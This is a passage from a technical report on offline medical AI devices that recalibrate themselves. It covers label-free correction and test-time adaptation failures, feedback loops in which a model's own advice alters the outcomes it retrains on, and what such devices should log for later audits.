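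The recalibration guarantee also depends on outcomes. In the two-candidate example, the proof assumes that the device receives each outcome before making the next prediction, and a clinic that learns of deaths a month later can't meet that condition. The guarantee covers only patients whose outcomes the device receives, which may leave out those the clinic sends to a distant hospital.

Finally, someone has to notice when a device reaches its limit. On a connected system, the maker can get an automatic alert. An offline device can only show a message, and a nurse who reads "calibration limit reached" may not know whether to trust the next score. The plan should therefore specify whether the device then keeps its last permitted settings, returns to the original ones, or stops giving risk estimates. None of these is always safest. Returning to the original settings could bring back the error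 the device had been correcting, while keeping the last ones could preserve a mistaken adjustment.

Under a sensible plan, the ward alarm would keep its last permitted settings, show the original score beside the adjusted one, and sound if either reached 20%. The ward would get more false alarms until someone came to check the device, but the adjustment couldn't silence an alarm the original model would have given. The message could also include a phone number and the current intercept, which is short enough for a nurse to read out to the maker. If nobody answers that number, the ward could be left with the extra alarms for months, and nurses may start to ignore them.

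## Whether a device can correct itself without trusted outcomes

An approved limit controls how far a device can move a setting, but the device still needs evidence about which way to move it. The best evidence comes from labels, but an offline clinic may have very few. Several methods correct a model using only the incoming data and the model's own outputs. Each assumes something about what has changed, and a device without labels usually can't check that assumption.

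### Why labels are missing

Guan and colleagues note that labels in healthcare are often delayed or unavailable. A disconnected clinic learns of some outcomes weeks late and may never learn what happened to the patients it sends to a distant hospital.

Labels can mislead a device more when they exist only for flagged patients than when they arrive late. Suppose a device screens 1,000 people for tuberculosis and flags 100. The clinic has few test kits, so it tests only those 100 and finds 30 cases. Another 20 of the 900 untested people also have tuberculosis. The true rate is 5%, but a device that counts untested people as healthy would calculate 3%, and one that counts only tested people would calculate 30%.

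The first of these errors can grow with each recalibration. A device that puts the rate at 3% lowers everyone's estimated risk, so it flags fewer people, the clinic tests fewer, and the next estimate is lower still. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't help, because nobody tests the people the device missed. Even a confirmed outcome can mislead if the patient stayed well only because staff acted on the device's warning.

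### Correcting for a changed disease rate

If a disease has become more or less common but otherwise looks the same, a device can correct its risk estimates with a simple formula:

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × (new rate of y / old rate of y)

Here p(y|x) is the model's original probability of diagnosis y for a patient with findings x, and p′(y|x) is the corrected probability. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The device multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by the ratio for that diagnosis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

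Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If the model scores a patient at 30%, the formula gives 0.30 × 0.20/0.10 = 0.60 for sepsis and 0.70 × 0.80/0.90 = 0.62 for no sepsis. After rescaling, the patient's risk is 0.60/1.22, or about 49%. Changing the intercept in logistic recalibration by the right amount gives the same answer.

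An offline device can estimate the new disease rate that the formula requires without labels, by counting its own alarms. Lipton, Wang and Smola described a general version of this method in 2018. Suppose tests before installation showed that a device flags 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. When 10% of patients have the disease, it flags 17% of all patients. If it starts to flag 24%, the estimated disease rate is 20%, since 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24.

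But the calculation is right only if sick and healthy people look the same to the device as they did in those tests. Suppose an ageing sensor makes more healthy people look sick, so the device flags 18% of them instead of 10%. The device again flags about 24% of all patients, and the calculation gives a disease rate of 20% when the true rate is still 10%. The device then raises everyone's estimated risk, which adds to the false alarms the sensor was already causing.

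An error in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose a new strain doubles the disease rate to 20% but causes milder early signs, so the device flags only 40% of the people who have it. It now flags 16% of all patients, from which it calculates a disease rate of about 9%. The device would then slightly lower every patient's estimated risk during an outbreak.

Extra data can sometimes distinguish between these possibilities. Guan and colleagues describe a detector for medical images that uses both the model's outputs and the images' features to tell a change in disease rate from a change in the images. It performed well on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. It can also detect when both have changed at once, which might help in the outbreak example, but it wouldn't give the device the new disease rate.

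Having a person enter the rate is safer. If a health ministry publishes weekly malaria rates, a nurse can type in the current one, which a faulty sensor can't affect. The rate will still be somewhat wrong for the clinic, because its patients differ from the rest of the district. For an offline risk model, though, this looks like the most useful correction that needs no labels, since it changes a single value that staff can check and reverse.

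### Making a model more confident

Test-time adaptation goes further and changes the model itself as unlabelled patients arrive. The best-known version, Tent, makes a neural network's predictions more confident by adjusting a small set of scaling values to lower their entropy. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each possible diagnosis. With two diagnoses, it is 0.69 when the model gives each a 50% probability, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0.06 for 99–1. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often right, so a model that has become less confident on images from a new scanner may recover if its confidence is restored.

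Adjusting a device to lower the entropy of its predictions makes sense for a scan, which either shows a tumour or doesn't, but much less sense for a risk estimate. If 1,000 patients each have a true 10% risk of deteriorating, the correct prediction for each of them is uncertain. Lowering their scores to 1% would cut the entropy from 0.33 to 0.06, but the device would then predict 10 deteriorations when about 100 would occur.

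Tent can fail badly on images too. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a model to find breast cancer in tissue images from one hospital, then let it adapt to images from others. About half of the images contained tumour. At one new hospital, the model initially labelled 37% of the images as tumour, and adaptation raised this to 48%, close to the true share. At another, it labelled only 15% as tumour before adaptation, and afterwards it labelled every image as normal.

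Nielen and colleagues traced this collapse to how the network groups images. It represents similar images close together, and a fixed boundary separates tumour from normal. Differences between the hospitals had already put many tumour images on the wrong side of that boundary. Each update tightened the groups and drew those images further into the normal group, so the next update started from even more lopsided predictions. Entropy can't reveal this mistake, because it is equally low for confident predictions whether they are right or wrong.

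Averages can hide such failures, so they offer little reassurance to a clinic with one device at one site. Across all pairs of hospitals, the model's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on tumour images and on normal images) was 87.4% without adaptation and 87.9% with Tent. But for a substantial fraction of the pairs, balanced accuracy with Tent fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

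Nielen and colleagues' remedy gives each predicted diagnosis equal influence on the updates. This raised balanced accuracy on the breast images to 96.5%, with no collapses. They acknowledge that the method may do worse when the mix of diagnoses shifts unevenly. Half the breast images were of tumours, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a clinic where one patient in twenty has the disease.

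### Longer tests and periodic resets

Short tests can make adaptation look better than it is. *Multi-Scale Global-Instance Prompt Tuning for Continual Test-time Adaptation in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a test in which models outlined structures in five sets of medical images, going through the same images three times. Dice scores measured how well each model's outlines overlapped with an expert's, from 0% (no overlap) to 100% (a perfect match). Tent, an adaptation method, averaged 68.1% in the first round, 61.9% in the second and 59.0% in the third. The unadapted model scored 65.9% in every round, so a test that ended after the first would have favored Tent.

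The best-known long test, *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), used ordinary photographs. It ran models on 7.5 million images at a time while distortions such as fog and blur slowly changed. All but one of the published methods tested eventually became less accurate than a model that never adapted. The exception, EATA, also did worse than the non-adapting model with a different type of neural network (38.5% accuracy compared with 42.0%).

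Press and colleagues then tested a very simple system that adapts to the new images but returns to its original weights after every 1,000 updates. Its average accuracy over this test and two shorter ones was 37.9%, compared with 35.5% for EATA, 20.5% for the frozen model and 9.2% for Tent. The figures are low because the photographs were heavily distorted. This is good evidence that a model that adapts can be more accurate than a frozen one, provided something stops its errors from building up.

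Resets worked because the model adapted to a new distortion quickly, reaching its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, and then deteriorated more slowly. The exact interval between resets made little difference unless it was very short. On a separate set of distortions, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 updates, 46.4% with one every 2,000 and 42.1% with one every 125.

An isolated clinic would struggle to copy this. At 20 patients a week, with one image each, collecting 12,500 images would take 12 years. A simpler model would need fewer images, but the maker would still have to choose a reset interval without knowing how fast the model learns or deteriorates at that site. There may also be little warning before a model fails. The weights of a collapsing model grow steadily, but Press and colleagues found that they became extremely large only after accuracy had collapsed.

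### Results on medical images

Recent tests on medical images have had mixed results. Huang (2026), in *When Online Adaptation Hurts*, tested a model trained on heart scans from Siemens machines on scans from Philips, GE and Canon machines in turn. The frozen model's average Dice score was 0.768. Four adapting methods scored between 0.739 and 0.742, and a fifth scored 0.674. Tent, one of the adapting methods, beat the frozen model on the Canon scans, 0.761 to 0.727, but did worse on the Philips and GE scans.

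Huang got a better result, 0.779, without changing the model, by averaging its answers over 28 resized and flipped copies of each scan. In a separate run, the score fell from 0.782 to 0.769 when Huang reweighted the predictions by how common each part of the heart was expected to be. This reweighting resembles the disease-rate correction, and probably failed because the new scans didn't match the expected proportions. Huang describes the paper as a research draft and gives no patient numbers or margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

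*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, and its results are more favourable to adaptation. It tested 20 methods on seven kinds of medical image. Most methods improved Dice scores on chest X-rays, but only 6 did on tissue slides. One test used brain-tumour scans from 60 patients in sub-Saharan Africa, a setting closer than most to those where people want offline AI. The unadapted model scored 0.595 on these scans, and the best method scored 0.668.

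The most consistent methods in that comparison made new images look more like the training images and did not change the model's weights. Together with Huang's result, this suggests that a device without labels should first try to improve the model's inputs. But Yu and colleagues tested each method on one new dataset at a time, so their results don't show whether the gains would last for months.

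Two recent reviews are also cautious. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) finds that current evidence doesn't favour any particular trigger or schedule for continual updates in clinical use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) says that self-adapting medical imaging "warrants severe caution". It also raises the concern that a model that adapts to patients' data can retain statistical traces of that data in its weights, even if the device deletes the data, and that someone who later inspects the model might find them. This weakens the privacy case for an offline device if it can be stolen.

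### A baseline that follows the patient

Even a device without a neural network can adapt until it stops sounding alarms. For example, a hypothetical home monitor records a patient's resting heart rate once a day and sounds an alarm if the rate is more than 20 beats a minute above a running baseline. After each comparison, the baseline moves 10% of the way towards the new reading, so the monitor can adjust to people whose normal rate is unusually high or low.

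Now suppose a patient with a baseline of 70 becomes ill, and their heart rate rises by one beat a minute each day. On day 1 the reading is 71, a gap of 1, and the baseline moves to 70.1. On day 2 the reading is 72 and the gap is 1.9. As the gap widens, the baseline moves faster. Once the gap is close to 10, the baseline rises about as fast as the heart rate, so the gap stops growing.

By day 60 the patient has a resting heart rate of 130, the baseline is about 120, and the alarm has never sounded. With a fixed baseline of 70, it would have sounded on day 21.

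The gap always settles at the daily rise divided by the fraction the baseline moves, here 1/0.10 = 10. Slower adaptation therefore helps by widening the gap, but it also produces more false alarms. The last column of the table shows a different patient, whose resting rate jumps by 25 beats and stays there for a harmless reason, such as a change of medicine.

| How far the baseline moves each day | Alarm for the patient who is getting worse | Days of false alarms after the harmless jump |
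|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | 3 |
| 5% | Never | 5 |
| 4% | Day 40 | 6 |
| 2% | Day 26 | 12 |
| 1% | Day 23 | 23 |
| Not at all | Day 21 | Every day |

Even when the baseline moves only 2% a day, the alarm would never sound for a heart rate that rose by 12 beats per minute each month.

Adaptive neural networks can have the same problem. Many adaptation methods use two copies of a model, called the teacher and the student. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and after each student update, the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way, often 0.1%, towards the student's. The teacher's update formula is the same as the heart monitor's, with a network's weights in place of a heart rate.

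Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that a slowly moving teacher only delays collapse. On one standard sequence of distorted photographs, a simple method averaged 27.3% accuracy with a moving teacher and 28.8% with a fixed one. When they repeated the sequence 20 times, the averages were 7.9% and 31.3%, compared with 18.0% for a model that never adapted. They also ran 40 long tests of four published methods. Accuracy ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 tests with a moving teacher and in three with a fixed one.

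A fixed teacher can also limit a model's accuracy. In one of the long tests, a method scored 52.8% with a moving teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. Sójka and colleagues also tried a teacher that moved ten times more slowly than usual. It beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but did much worse over 100. The best speed therefore depends on how long the device will run before somebody checks it, which a maker can't reliably predict for a remote clinic. In the same study, the 2023 system that resets periodically still had the highest average accuracy of all the methods compared when the models processed 64 images at a time.

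### Limits, resets and false alarms

The maker of the heart monitor could add a fixed outer limit, so that the alarm sounds at any rate above 120 whatever the baseline. For the patient who is getting worse, the alarm would sound on day 51. With a limit of 100, it would sound on day 31, but it would also sound every day for a patient whose normal rate is 105.

Another option is to keep the baseline within 10 beats of its starting value. This also triggers an alarm on day 31, and the monitor can still adjust to the harmless jump of 25 beats within a few days. After a harmless jump of 35 beats, though, the alarms would continue until someone entered a new baseline.

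With a monthly reset to 70, the alarm would sound on day 31 as well, because the gap would suddenly be 31 beats. But the patient with the harmless jump would have about three days of false alarms after every reset. Similarly, each reset of a risk model brings back any error the model had corrected.

Guan and colleagues describe the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method for detecting slow changes by adding up small deviations from an expected value. For example, the monitor could add each day's beats above 75 to a running total and sound an alarm when the total passes 50. The patient who is getting worse would set off the alarm on day 15, six days earlier than with the fixed baseline. However, a harmless permanent rise of only 6 beats would also set it off, after 51 days.

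None of these remedies can show whether a change is harmless. Someone has to examine the patient, and a nurse who finds nothing wrong can then enter a new baseline by hand. The remedies can't identify bad data either, since a faulty sensor or a person feeding in false readings can skew the calibration of any device that learns only from its inputs.

### Asking for a few outcomes

A device can still use unlabelled data to detect when it needs labels. Guan and colleagues describe a system that monitors its incoming data for changes and, after detecting one, periodically prompts experts to label some cases. In a clinic, the device could select patients at random, including ones it hadn't flagged, and prompt a nurse to find out what happened to them. Random selection avoids the problem in the tuberculosis example, where nobody tested the people the device had missed.

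Suppose the device expects 5% of patients to deteriorate, or about 10 in a sample of 200. If the true rate had doubled, about 20 would deteriorate, and the sample would usually be large enough to show the difference. It would be too small to check the device's accuracy for high-risk patients separately, and patients without phones would be harder to trace. If the clinic saw 20 relevant patients a week, it would need ten weeks to reach 200, even if it followed up every one.

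Ten weeks is a long time in an outbreak, so the device should warn staff as soon as it detects the change. It should not adjust its risk estimates until the nurse has entered the outcomes.

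## When a system learns from outcomes its own advice has changed

A device can compare its predictions with the outcomes a nurse enters, but its own warnings may have changed those outcomes. Suppose a ward alarm estimates that a patient has a 40% risk of deteriorating. A nurse calls a doctor, the doctor treats the patient early, and the patient stays well. The record now shows that someone with those vital signs stayed well. After enough records like this, a device that recalibrates itself will estimate a low risk for such patients. The alarm then stays silent for the next such patient, who doesn't get the early treatment that kept the others well.

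Every outcome in this example is correct and none is missing, unlike in the tuberculosis example, but the outcomes show how patients do when staff act on a warning. A nurse deciding whether to act needs to know what would happen if nobody did. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) compares this problem to flu vaccination. Where nobody has had the vaccine, the risk of flu justifies a vaccination campaign. If the campaign works, flu becomes rare, and a risk estimate based on the latest figures would make the vaccine seem unnecessary.

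Advice can also make a prediction come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that affect what they predict, contrasts two hospital examples. If staff arrange extra care because a model predicts that a patient will need to return to hospital, the patient may not need to return, but if doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient may die as a result.

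*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of the second kind. A model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital requires at least a 10% chance before it offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Patients like this stop getting ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out.

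### A score that predicts its own effect

Liley and colleagues worked out what happens if someone repeatedly refits a model while clinicians use it to decide on treatment. They assume that each round brings new but similar patients, that treatment keeps working equally well, and that a higher score leads to more treatment. Each refit uses only the latest round of data, which includes patients' findings before treatment and their outcomes afterwards, but not who got treated. They also assume that each refit estimates the average risk in those data perfectly.

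For any given kind of patient, each score then depends only on the one before:

new score = h(old score)

The function h is decreasing because a higher score leads to more treatment, fewer events and therefore a lower next score. The new score equals the old one at exactly one value, and at that value the score correctly predicts what happens when clinicians act on it.

Whether refitting reaches that value depends on how steeply h falls there. If the slope is −1 or steeper, the scores eventually alternate between two values, unless they started at the balance point. They settle if treatment changes only slightly with the score and risk changes only slightly with treatment.

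In an invented example, patients have a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment removes a share of that risk equal to k times the score. The rule is then

new score = 0.4 × (1 − k × old score)

With k = 2, a score of 40% leads to treatment that removes 80% of the risk, so 8% of patients have the event. The next version of the model gives similar patients a score of 8%. Their treatment removes only 16% of the risk, so 33.6% of them have the event.

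| Version of the model | Score (k = 2) | Patients who have the event (k = 2) | Score (k = 2.5) | Patients who have the event (k = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 8% | 40% | 0% |
| Second | 8% | 33.6% | 0% | 40% |
| Third | 33.6% | 13.1% | 40% | 0% |
| Fourth | 13.1% | 29.5% | 0% | 40% |
| After many refits | 22% | 22% | Alternates | Alternates |
| First version, kept frozen | 40% | 8% | 40% | 0% |

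The slope is −0.8 when k = 2, so the scores settle near 22%. It is −1 when k = 2.5, and the scores alternate between 40% and 0% forever.

With k = 2, the frozen model looks badly wrong because it predicts a 40% risk but only 8% of patients have the event. After many refits, the score matches the outcomes exactly, but nearly three times as many patients have the event as under the frozen model. Patients also get less treatment, which could be an advantage if the treatment is scarce or has serious side effects. But Liley and colleagues show that the scores that refitting settles on don't generally make the best use of limited treatment.

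The harm is smaller when the treatment is weaker, so the loop is most dangerous for devices whose advice helps patients most. With k = 1, 24% of patients have the event under the frozen model and about 29% after many refits.

Refitting on all the data so far would stop the alternation, but the score would still be too low. If k = 2.5 and the batches are equal in size, the score drops from 40% to 20%, half the untreated risk, and stays there. An approved limit on how far the intercept can move does somewhat better. If k = 2 and the intercept can't move more than 0.5 from its original value, the score stops falling at about 29%, and 17% of patients have the event.

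### Simulations with hospital records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated predictions that come true because clinicians follow them. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database, in which about 10% of patients died. They set each model's initial threshold to flag 20% of survivors by mistake. When a simulated clinician followed one of these false alarms, the patient was recorded as a death in the next batch of training data, as if doctors had switched the patient to palliative care. They then updated the model, reset its threshold to keep the apparent false-alarm rate at 20%, and tested it against patients' true outcomes.

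When clinicians followed every prediction, the true rate of false alarms rose with each update. The AUC of a logistic regression model barely changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order.

The simulation also compared a random forest updated every year with one trained on the first two years and then frozen. The updated model had a much better AUC when outcomes were clean, as is usual, but the frozen one did better when the model's own errors had altered the outcomes.

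Among the update methods compared, those that used only the most recent data caused some of the fastest increases in false alarms, and those that kept the original training data caused the slowest. This complicates self-calibration, because recent data are also the best guide to ordinary drift.

Adam and colleagues rightly call this a worst-case analysis, since most false alarms on a real ward lead to extra checks, which are rarely fatal. The false-alarm rate rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement. In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same team warns that a model can eventually predict its own outputs instead of patients' outcomes. Various learning techniques failed to prevent this.

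In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated a model whose warnings save some patients. The study used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. For the main retraining test, the researchers divided intensive-care records from Boston into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and applied it to the next. They changed the records of 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted to show that they had survived, retrained the model on the changed records, and repeated the process.

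After one retraining, the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model's warnings had no effect. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, 73% of survivors got a false alarm, up from 56%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as Liley and colleagues' result would suggest.

That is a surprisingly large drop from preventing one predicted death in twenty. Part of it may come from another assumption in the simulation, that 1% of the patients the model correctly predicted would survive died of neglect. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the model flags 90 of them and correctly clears 450 survivors, then preventing 5% of the predicted deaths changes four or five records, and so does adding the deaths from neglect. Averaged over all the retrainings, the false-alarm rate was 40% when warnings had no effect, 52% when they prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and 59% when they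 prevented half. The rate rose less between 5% and half than between no effect and 5%, which also suggests that something else was contributing.

One model's advice can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney-injury model whose warnings prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted. The training data for a second model, which predicted death, included 1,074 deaths, 404 of them after a kidney injury. Preventing the injuries removed 185 of these deaths from the data. A new model trained on the altered data gave false alarms for 46% of survivors instead of 37%. A clinic with two sealed devices from different makers could have this problem, and neither device would have a record of the other's advice.

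### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can harm patients even when its predictions remain accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and continues radiotherapy only for the patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

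As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients in each group. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. The new policy reduces the number of survivors from 100 to 80, but the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It rises because the hospital's decision has widened the difference in survival between the two tumour groups.

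In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects. Conversely, if a model leads doctors to save high-risk patients, its AUC may fall, and the hospital may withdraw it even though it was working. The paper's exact results cover only a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

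Calibration is more informative, at least while the model is frozen. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, and only 20% do. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was well calibrated before use and stays well calibrated afterwards, acting on it made no difference to outcomes. A calibration gap that appears after deployment can therefore be a sign that the model's advice is changing patients' outcomes, though ordinary drift can also cause one. The gap doesn't show whether the advice helps or harms them.

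Self-calibration removes this sign. The device would lower its prediction for fast-growing tumours to 20% to match the new records, and the hospital would keep withholding a treatment that helps. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a device is safe, and it is especially weak evidence when the device has recalibrated itself.

### Evidence from real patients

All of these results come from mathematics or simulation. It is hard to find a documented case in which a clinical model was updated on outcomes its own advice had changed and then harmed patients. This isn't very reassuring, because few clinical models are known to retrain themselves in everyday use.

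Such a case would also be hard to prove. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that comparing results before and after a hospital introduces a model can't separate the model's effect from other trends. If fewer patients deteriorate, the warnings may have worked, or the patients may have been healthier.

There is evidence for parts of the loop, though. Adam and colleagues mention a pneumonia model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment, not the asthma, kept more of them alive. The doctors weren't following the model's advice, but a model retrained on the results of its own advice could make the same mistake.

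Warnings can also change many outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* cites preliminary results from a randomised trial suggesting that CONCERN, an early-warning system based on nurses' records, reduced deaths by 35.6%. If that figure is right, about a third of the deaths that would have happened without the system are missing from the records used to retrain it.

Self-fulfilling predictions were a problem in medicine before AI. If doctors stop treatment because they consider it futile, the patient usually dies, which seems to confirm their judgement. Some of these patients would have died anyway, but once treatment stops, nobody finds out which ones. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that a system that learns from the results of its own decisions could make this problem worse.

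### Remedies and their costs

The EU's AI Act requires makers to reduce the risk of feedback loops but doesn't specify how. The simplest step is to record which advice staff followed. Vaid and colleagues call for this, as does *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Mount Sinai's press release on the final version of their study. Recording takes staff time and doesn't fix the model by itself. When Vaid and colleagues gave their models this information, the models tended to rely on it too heavily and performed worse on new patients.

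The device could instead use the record to leave out patients whose care its advice had changed, but this can bias what it learns because staff don't choose whom to treat at random. Suppose 100 patients each get a score of 40%, and a nurse correctly judges that half of them have a 60% risk and the other half 20%. She gets treatment for the first half only. A device that learns from the untreated patients would then wrongly lower the score from 40% to 20%.

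Leaving every flagged patient out of the data avoids this error and requires no record of what staff did. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, it worked almost as well as knowing exactly which labels were false. Vaid and colleagues removed patients whose predictions staff had acted on, but this didn't fully correct the rise in false alarms. This may be because the removed patients included some who really would have died, and such patients were already rare in the data. Leaving out flagged patients also means recalibrating the device without data on the high-risk patients for whom its accuracy matters most.

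#### Leaving some patients unscored

Liley and colleagues suggest choosing some patients at random and not calculating a score for them. These patients' outcomes show what happens without the model's advice, and comparing them with other patients' outcomes shows whether the advice helps. The maker could instead calculate the scores but hide them, which would also let it check each prediction against the outcome.

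Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give some reason to think that a small share of unaffected cases could help a lot. They studied image and language models that are retrained partly on their own outputs. If a model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, the total added bias cannot exceed δ × (m + k)/m over any number of rounds, where m is the number of new human-labelled examples in each round and k is the number of model-labelled ones. If one new example in ten has a human label, the limit is 10δ. This is only a loose analogy for a clinic, because advice there changes what happens to patients, not just how they are labelled.

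A single clinic would learn slowly from unscored patients. If it sees 20 relevant patients a week and leaves 10% of them unscored, it has about 104 unscored patients after a year. If five of them have the event, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Together, 200 such clinics would have 20,800 unscored patients and about 1,040 events, which is plenty for recalibration.

But the unscored patients lose any benefit of the device. If its warnings would have prevented one event in five, about 208 unscored patients a year would suffer avoidable harm. Leaving patients unscored is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the device works, because they serve the same purpose as the control group in a trial. Once there is good evidence that the device saves lives, an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow it.

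The device may also affect unscored patients. A nurse who has seen hundreds of alarms may start to recognise the same warning signs without one. That is good for patients, but it means the comparison underestimates the device's effect.

#### Modelling the effect of treatment

A causal model is meant to estimate what would happen to a patient with and without a treatment. In the earlier example with k = 2, the first score of 40% led to treatment that removed 80% of the risk, and 8% of patients had the event. A device programmed with the correct 80% reduction could divide 8% by 0.20 and recover the untreated risk of 40%. But if it were programmed with a 60% reduction, it would get 20%, and with a 90% reduction, it would get 80%.

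The correction is therefore only as good as the estimate of the treatment's effect. Balcarcel and colleagues say this estimate should ideally come from randomised trials. Researchers can use ordinary records instead, but they must then assume that the records include every important reason why some patients got treatment and others didn't. A nurse's feeling that a patient "looks bad" is often one of those reasons, and it may not be in the record.

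Liley and colleagues also point out that it is difficult to tell the effects of treatment from ordinary drift. If a treatment improves, fewer treated patients will have the event even though their risk without treatment is the same. A device that still uses the old estimate of the treatment's effect will lower these patients' scores.

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is a cluster-randomised trial, in which some wards or hospitals use the model and others don't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test, but it can take years.

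### What an offline device can do by itself

An offline device can hide the scores of randomly chosen patients and leave flagged patients out of its calculations, but it still depends on staff to enter outcomes and usually treatments. An insulin pump doesn't need staff to enter treatments because it delivers the insulin itself and records every dose. Without treatment records, a risk model in a clinic can't distinguish a patient who stayed well because the risk was low from one who stayed well because a nurse acted on the warning.

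The device can also check for one sign of a feedback loop. Adam and colleagues suggest measuring the share of recorded events that the model had flagged, then comparing that share from before and after staff began using the model. The share rises if false alarms are turning into recorded events, and it should fall if warnings are preventing events in flagged patients. Ordinary drift can change it too, so a change is a reason to investigate but doesn't justify automatic correction.

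Some devices can avoid the problem by learning from something their advice can't change. Vaid and colleagues note that treatment can't alter a diagnosis that was already true when the model made its prediction. If a device estimates whether a patient has malaria, the clinic can check that estimate against a blood test taken at the same visit, before any treatment. The clinic would still have to test some patients the device hadn't flagged.

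The rule suggested earlier for a ward alarm, which sounds it whenever either the original or the adjusted score reaches 20%, also helps with this problem. Patients whose original score is 40% will still set off the alarm, however far the adjusted score falls. The rule wouldn't help in the ECMO example, where a high predicted risk leads doctors to withhold treatment.

A new device could start by running silently, making predictions in real time without showing them to clinicians, so that its advice couldn't affect the outcomes. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes this for a kidney-injury model designed to run on a hospital's own premises. In a clinic that sees 20 relevant patients a week, six months of silent running would cover about 520 patients. If 26 of them had the event, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%, which is precise enough for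 a modest correction to the model's intercept.

After that, the device could keep its settings until the maker's next visit, when a technician could install a correction based on unscored patients from all 200 clinics. The drawback is that for the first six months the device would identify patients at risk without alerting anyone. A hospital with other warning systems might accept that, but a clinic with none might prefer to start with an imperfect alarm.

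## Auditing a disconnected device that changes itself

A technician who visits a clinic to install a correction may also have to explain something the device did months earlier. Suppose a patient on the ward in the invented alarm example collapsed in August after the device scored her at 17% and sounded no alarm. The version that researchers tested would have scored her at 30% and called a nurse. An investigator needs to know which version scored her and why it differed from the tested one.

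An investigator can read a frozen device's version number and look up the tests done on that version. A device that recalibrates itself every month goes through a dozen versions a year, and if it is offline, nobody else has a copy of them. The investigator has to rely on what the device recorded at the time.

### What the device has to record

The table lists the minimum, with invented entries for the ward alarm.

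| What to record | Example | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings before and after the change | Intercept moved from 0 to −0.75, slope stayed at 1 | Why the patient scored 17% instead of 30% |
| Trigger | Predicted rate 10%, observed rate 5% | Whether the device's rules allowed a change |
| Data used | 1,000 patients from February to July, 50 of whom deteriorated | Whether those patients resembled this one |
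| Test result | Passed on average, with no separate test for high-risk patients | What the device checked before changing |
| Time | 2 a.m. on 1 August | Which patients the new version advised on |
| Advice given | Patient's readings, score of 17%, no alarm | What the nurse saw |

Each piece of advice also needs a label that identifies the exact settings that produced it. Paulsen's slides for the FDA mention a version history as one way to tell users about changes, but a list of versions doesn't show which version produced the advice for a particular patient.

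These records take up little space for a simple risk model. At one kilobyte per patient, a clinic that sees 20 relevant patients a week would add about a megabyte a year. Old versions of a language model take up much more space. Twelve monthly copies of a model the size of Aletheia's, at 1.93 GB each, would fill 23 GB, so a maker might store only the weights that changed.

Good records can conflict with privacy. The cases that Aletheia stores contain no name or patient number, so a thief who takes the laptop learns very little about anyone, as Walusimbi and colleagues intended. But an investigator can't use these records to find out what the software suggested for a particular patient. One compromise is to give each consultation a random number in the device's log and write that number beside the patient's name in the clinic's paper register.

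### A log that reveals tampering

Anyone who controls the device, including a manufacturer or hospital facing a lawsuit, can edit an ordinary log. Hash-chaining the log makes such edits detectable.

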